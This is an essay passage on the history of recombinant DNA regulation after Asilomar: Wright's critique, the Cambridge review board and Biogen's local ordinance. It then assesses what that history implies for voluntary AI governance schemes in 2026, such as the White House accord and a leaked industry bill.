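The main alternative to Wright's account is that officials relaxed the rules because they had learned that the risks were low. Fredrickson thought the 1976 guidelines had been flawed from the start because the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have told them how unlikely K12 was to cause an epidemic. He also regretted that the NIH had included no procedure for revising the rules. On this view, the Falmouth meeting corrected a mistake, and politics caused much of the delay that followed.

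The evidence did improve. By about 1978 researchers had completed more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA without any sign of harm. In survival tests, the altered bacteria usually lost out to ordinary ones. Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH had also tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into K12. Living bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect mice. Some preparations of bacterial viruses carrying two joined copies of that DNA did, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

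The officials in charge also did not simply give scientists what they wanted. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the RAC, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir that some organisers of Asilomar later wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson kept both the committee and the guidelines. Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of this research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen.

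Wright replies, according to the 1996 reviewer, that the science was too uncertain throughout the period for any particular policy to follow from it. The early safety record illustrates her point. If 250 independent trials produce no accidents, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate is below about 1.2 per cent (three divided by 250). Each investigation involved many separate experiments, so the real figure was probably much lower. But researchers had done this work under containment, so its safety was partly a test of the precautions they now wanted to remove.

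This reply shows that officials had to use judgement, but not that the evidence was unimportant to them. The findings about K12 made weak rules for K12 much easier to defend than they had been in 1975. They gave less support to relaxing the rules for other organisms or for large-scale production, and interests probably explain more of those changes.

Neither Fredrickson nor Wright was neutral. He was defending his own decisions, and she had joined the controversy before she wrote its history. According to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), she was the faculty member who raised the issue at the University of Michigan in 1976, when the university planned to invest in a recombinant DNA laboratory.

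The later safety record is strong evidence that the common uses of the technology were safe. But officials did not have that evidence in 1978 or 1980, so it cannot show that they had good reasons for their decisions. Fredrickson applied the same principle to Asilomar in 1991, arguing that nobody should judge the conference by the absence of accidents since. The principle also applies to the relaxation of the rules. The 1978 revision looks fairly sound by this standard, because it involved two public hearings and 170 letters of comment and ended with a broader RAC. The public accounts of the conclusions reached at Bethesda and Falmouth look worse, because they left out doubts that some participants had expressed.

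### The Cambridge review board

Wright's account is complicated by events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where people outside science changed the rules. In the summer of 1976, Harvard's plan for a new laboratory alarmed the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and the city council halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA work. The city then appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. The board heard 75 hours of testimony over about four months, according to Park and Thacher.

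In January 1977 the board recommended that research continue under stricter rules than the NIH's. The next month the council passed an ordinance that banned experiments needing the highest level of containment and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* lists six other places, including Ann Arbor and Princeton, where residents debated local rules instead of simply adopting the federal ones. Baltimore complained to MIT that the Cambridge ordinance stopped him from doing research that the NIH allowed.

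The board kept part of Asilomar's framing. It described the philosophical issues as beyond its assignment, which was to assess dangers to public health. But considering public health also raised questions that the scientists had hardly discussed, such as where a laboratory's waste water went and who lived next door.

These questions became more important when companies arrived. The historian Robin Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), summarised in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), describes how local rules helped the industry to grow. When Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, the city discovered that it had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. Biogen helped to revive it. The company agreed to sterilise its waste on site and accept health monitoring, inspections and fees, but wanted in return a permit that the city would not reopen every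 year. In April 1981 the council voted eight to one for a new ordinance that replaced the annual permit review with an annual inspection.

Biogen had practical reasons to prefer strict rules that were unlikely to change. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance, but gave up after residents objected and the city considered a ban. Later, banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had its approval. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules.

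Scheffler criticises Wright for assuming that light regulation suited researchers. His evidence comes from one region, and Genentech chose its California site partly to avoid local rules. But the evidence shows that companies did not always want weaker controls, so their interests alone cannot explain why federal controls weakened.

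## What does Wright's history change when Asilomar is held up as a model for AI governance?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite Asilomar as proof that researchers can restrain themselves, and some have tried to repeat it. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and academics to the same conference centre. They produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary commitments on research, ethics and long-term issues. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute cited the principles in an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of more powerful systems for six months. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. No leading AI company paused, whereas biologists everywhere had observed the 1974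 moratorium.

### Asilomar as a success story

Papers on AI policy usually mention Asilomar briefly and favourably. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which argues for cooperation among people who disagree about AI, calls the conference a landmark and links it to a "forthright open and public discussion" of genetic technology. Wright's history makes that link hard to accept, because it shows how tightly the organisers controlled the guest list and the agenda. The open discussion came later, in places such as Cambridge, largely among people who had not attended the conference.

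*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Asilomar as a precedent for limiting the spread of dangerous knowledge when AI systems do research, but Asilomar limited experiments, not the publication of results.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) writes that the moratorium and the conference are widely regarded as successes, and suggests genetic engineering as a model for governing AI that is cheap to develop but dangerous. In a table of features that affect governance, he marks genetic engineering as not "dual use" (having both civilian and military applications). He explains that this entry reflects policy at the time of Asilomar, and that he treats recombinant DNA separately from biological weapons because of the international ban on them.

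Asilomar's organisers gave the same reason for leaving weapons out. They were deciding what to discuss for three and a half days, but half a century later their decision appears in a policy table as a feature of the technology. This also affects the comparison with AI, which Vermeer does count as dual use. Wright's idea of discourse is meant to explain why such a decision persists, which the organisers' control over their own agenda cannot explain.

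### What Grace found

Grace's 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more careful than these brief references. She examined whether Asilomar resembled efforts to prepare for AI, and whether it had worked. She found that in both cases the risks were new and hard to reason about, and scientists could not safely learn by trial and error. But many eminent biologists were worried about their own field, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that people were ready to do, while most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least fifteen years away.

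The first of these differences has since shrunk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

According to Grace, the conference met its immediate aims, but the dangers turned out to be close to nonexistent, so nobody knows how well the precautions would have handled a real one. She illustrates the problem with a hypothetical organism that escapes about once a month. New precautions that halve the chance of an escape would halve the harm if the organism causes stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation.

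She also doubted that, without firm proof of danger, the participants would have stopped a large area of research that looked moderately dangerous. Many wanted to avoid outside regulation and get back to their experiments, and some believed on principle that nobody should constrain science. Berg, Watson and Singer had noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Even Pollack, who made the original phone call to Berg, said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

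On control by small groups, Grace reports that the organisers had intended to issue their statement without a vote and held one because the participants insisted. Cohen and Boyer later complained that people had been afraid to disagree. Grace is also uneasy that the people with the most relevant expertise stood to gain the most if the research continued, which makes it difficult to tell whether the guest list was sensible or self-serving.

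Grace therefore reached several of Wright's concerns independently, partly through Krimsky's book and interviews with Berg and Baltimore. She treats them mainly as flaws that could lead to bad decisions about safety. Wright is more interested in who gained authority from the process and how they used it afterwards.

Grace's study also contains some support for Wright. Berg thought that, after Congress had taken up the subject, people lost interest in banning the research because of its commercial prospects. He was recalling events from decades earlier, and most of the investment came after the main bills had stalled, but he had no reason to favour Wright's interpretation.

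### Who in AI governance cites Wright?

Writers on AI appear to make little direct use of Wright's work. Grace and Vermeer do not cite her. Neither do Blue and Hogan, although they cite another article from the 2001 journal issue that included her essay "Legitimating genetic engineering".

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) quotes that essay, though not *Molecular Politics*. Green uses it to argue that technology companies adopt the language of ethics to keep control of their own affairs. He cites Wright's claim that the biologists "redefined the genetic engineering problem as a technical one", and says that companies and computer scientists now redefine moral questions in the same way.

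Green's main example is an expert group on AI that advised the European Commission. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was asked to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, and says that industry representatives removed them. Green compares this to the subjects that Asilomar's organisers excluded. A closer parallel is the weapons treaty that Asilomar's plasmid group proposed and the Summary Statement omitted.

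Green is less convincing on why the conference took place. He writes that calls for public participation frightened biologists into organising it. But biologists raised the alarm themselves in 1973, when few people outside the field had heard of the technique.

### The critics who reach similar conclusions

Blue and Hogan make the fullest case against using Asilomar as a model for AI, relying on Hurlbut, Krimsky and other critics. They argue that the 2017 conference promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They also say it excluded the public from writing the principles and strengthened the industry's control over regulation. Prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent.

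The best evidence against using Asilomar as a model comes from people who had supported the original conference. Many of the 1975 organisers attended a meeting in 2000 where participants agreed that their approach no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had weakened scientists' claim to govern themselves. In 2008 Berg advised publicly funded scientists to start working with the public on regulation early, because it would "simply be too late" once company scientists dominated a field.

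Other parts of Blue and Hogan's argument are weaker. They describe the 2017 sessions as partly about ways to circumvent regulation, but the law session they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. They also treat catastrophic risk as a distraction from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination, a position that was easier to argue in 2024 than it is now.

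The 2017 agenda was much broader than the one in 1975, covering jobs, law and superintelligence. The complaint about it is nearly the reverse of Wright's complaint about 1975, when Baltimore kept the discussion to immediate laboratory hazards and put larger questions aside. Even with a broader agenda, whoever chooses the subjects still has power over the discussion.

Hurlbut argued in his 2025 essay in *Science* that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has "engendered reactive distrust" in the long run. Berg, by contrast, believed that scientists earned trust by raising the dangers themselves. Each could be right about a different period. The participants in 2000 noted that assurances about containment had failed to calm the disputes over genetically modified food in the 1990s. But those disputes had other causes, including unease about large companies, so they are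 only weak evidence about Asilomar's effects.

Luis Campos, a Rice University historian and lead organiser of the 2025 anniversary meeting, described three competing memories of Asilomar in his welcome address. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) summarises them as a model of ethical self-governance, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist, self-serving attempt to escape regulation.

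Vermeer describes the first memory, and Green and Blue and Hogan hold something like the third. The idea of a needless disruption also has a counterpart in AI, where some people think safety rules mainly help foreign competitors. Wright is closest to the critics who remember Asilomar as an attempt to escape regulation, but her argument is more complex. The organisers wanted NIH rules, and she objects to how they defined the problem those rules would solve.

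### Four questions for the AI policies of 2026

Wright's history suggests four questions about a voluntary scheme: who is invited, what is off the agenda, who judges the hazard, and what happens to binding law as commercial stakes grow. *Molecular Politics* is not about AI, so the answers that follow are not Wright's claims.

Two American proposals make good test cases. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their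 internal controls are due a month later.

The other proposal is a bill that Anthropic circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

At Asilomar, scientists proposed their own rules and a government agency adopted them. An elected president is a party to the accord from the start, which gives it a better claim to speak for the public, but its promises are between the government and the developers. Britain's GMAG went further by including union members, who represented people who worked with the hazard but did not run the laboratories. An AI equivalent might include employees who test models, or people whose jobs depend on those models.

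Few people had seen Anthropic's bill before it leaked. After critics objected, the company said that the bill's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so outsiders had some influence once they could read the text. But secrecy at this stage matters less than it would have at Asilomar, because Congress would still have to debate a bill in public before it became law.

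Safety teams, auditors and internal controls concern how a company develops AI. They do not settle whether the company should build a particular system, whether armed forces should use that system, or who should receive the profits. Critics similarly complained that Asilomar paid more attention to means than to ends. Someone should answer these questions, though the accord does not need to answer all of them.

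Having the outside auditors judge the hazard is an improvement on 1975, when the plasmid group wanted the scientist in charge of an experiment to have the final say. Pollack's remark about explaining away his own worries is a good argument for outside review. But the companies will hire the auditors, who may hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a client. How well the audits work will depend largely on who writes the January standards and whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

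Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would therefore make the final decision, which is a more independent check than any at Asilomar. The high threshold is similar to the focus on epidemics at Bethesda and Falmouth, because it would exclude models that could do serious harm without threatening an imminent catastrophe, though other laws might cover those harms.

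**What happens to binding law?** In the 1970s voluntary compliance by American companies took the place of a federal law, and worries about foreign competition later helped weaken the British rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a similar argument about AI, that countries must give up safety rules to win a technological race. In 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law.

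Abiri replies that the advantage would not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that removed its safeguards might gain only a brief lead. This is a good objection to permanent deregulation, but it would not persuade a government that expects even a short lead to be decisive.

Companies with commercial stakes sometimes accept legal regulation. Scheffler found that Boston's biotechnology firms accepted binding local rules because they and their investors valued predictability. Anthropic's bill is consistent with that motive, since a company that wanted no law would have little reason to draft one. But Biogen helped revive a local ordinance, whereas Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. Local rules were the main way that people outside science influenced genetic engineering in the United States,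 and an override would close off that route for AI.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Most of the researchers at Asilomar worked for universities or public institutes, and companies entered the field later. The leading AI developers have mostly been companies from the start. This difference makes Asilomar a poor model for AI, but it makes Wright's questions about commercial interests easier to answer, because an AI company's financial interest in its own safety rules is clear without archival research.

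The years from 1978 to 1981 are a better comparison for AI governance than the Asilomar conference itself. By then companies were aiming for large-scale production, and officials were relying on them to comply voluntarily. People who cite Asilomar as a precedent for AI seldom mention this period, though Wright devotes much of her book to it.

AI also has no equivalent of the NIH, whose leverage came from paying for most of the relevant American research. Grace considers that leverage an important reason for the guidelines' success. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes computing power as a substitute, because advanced AI needs a great deal of it and whoever controls access can set conditions. But a government would probably need new legal powers to use that control, and the result would no longer be self-regulation.

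People also had reasons other than funding to comply. Nobody enforced the moratorium, and Grace reports that companies, which were not required to follow the guidelines, did so more rigorously than most academic institutions. The companies had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. AI companies might respond to similar incentives, but the failure of the 2023 call for a pause suggests that these would not lead them to stop work while competitors continue.

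The harms differ as well. Containment was an obvious remedy for organisms that might escape from a laboratory, but AI companies release their products on purpose, and much of the danger comes from what customers do with them or how the systems behave in use. Vermeer adds that the end products of AI development are digital, including the model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. Anyone who obtains a copy can make more. Security against theft resembles containment, but it doesn't prevent harm from products that a company chooses to sell.

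### Voluntary action as a first step towards law

The best argument for voluntary action is speed. Scientists could start the moratorium without waiting for any government, and the NIH had interim rules about two years before the first bill reached Congress. The White House Accord allows about three months between the signatures and the deadline for auditors, which would be very fast for legislation.

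A public promise also gives other people something to enforce. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists' acceptance of responsibility in 1975 as "a speech act carried out in front of witnesses". The witnesses can complain if the scientists break their word, and legislators can build on existing rules, as Cambridge's review board did when it took the NIH guidelines and asked for stricter ones. Issues in Science and Technology treats Asilomar as a small part of a longer public process and argues that self-policing by experts is never sufficient.

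Voluntary restraint can also lead to bad law. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold their findings on nuclear fission. After the war the United States made whole categories of nuclear information secret by law, and Issues in Science and Technology describes how officials used that secrecy against their critics.

A voluntary start also doesn't determine whether a law will follow. After the same moratorium and conference, Britain legally required notification of genetic engineering and the United States did not. The accord could likewise become the basis for a statute or a reason not to pass one. Clear, public standards in January would make a statute easier to write, because Congress could require every developer to meet them, including companies that never signed.
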